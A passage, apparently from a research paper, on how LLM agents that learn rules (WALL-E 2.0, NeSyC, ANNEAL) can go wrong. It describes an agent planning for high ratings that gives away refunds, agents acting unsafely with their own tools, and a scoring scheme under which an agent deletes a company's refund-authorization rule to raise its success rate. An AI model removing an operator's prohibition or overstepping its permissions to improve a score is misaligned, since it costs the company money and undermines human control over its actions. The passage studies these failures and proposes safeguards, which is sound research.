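The rule that customers who get a refund give better ratings may well be true. If so, it would cause no prediction errors, and an agent that looks for prediction errors would have no reason to revise it. The fault lies in the goal, because an agent that plans for high ratings will use the rule to give away money, and a better planner will do so more efficiently.

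Shao and colleagues had agents create a tool for a harmless task and then gave them a similar task with a hidden risk, such as unpacking an archive designed to overwrite system files. On average, the agents behaved unsafely in 65.5% of these cases, either because the tool was flawed or because they used it without the necessary checks. WALL-E 2.0's rules, which an LLM writes as Python functions, could fail in a similar way if the agent applies them in a situation they don't account for.

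A rule base is easier to correct than a store of memories. A person can read the refund rule, see that it is a bad basis for decisions and delete it, but finding the one memory among hundreds that has shifted an LLM's behaviour is harder. Many learned rules also add restrictions, so learning them can't directly permit something that was forbidden.

The danger is greater when the agent tests and removes rules. Suppose a company supplies the rule that every refund needs a valid claim. The records contain 50 refunds that the payment system accepted, and 20 of them had no valid claim. NeSyC gives rules a higher score for allowing actions that worked. The agent allows only 30 of the 50 refunds under the company's rule, so removing the rule raises the true positive rate from 0.6 to 1.0. If the agent does equally well with or without the rule on refunds that the system refused, removing it gives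 the higher score.

This mistake occurs because the score counts a rule about what the agent may do as a prediction about what will work. Keeping the two kinds of rule separate avoids the problem. ANNEAL stores prohibitions and obligations separately and blocks patches that would weaken them, even if those patches would raise its success rate. It would also have to check individual actions against these prohibitions and obligations, because an agent can make an improper refund without changing any of its operators.
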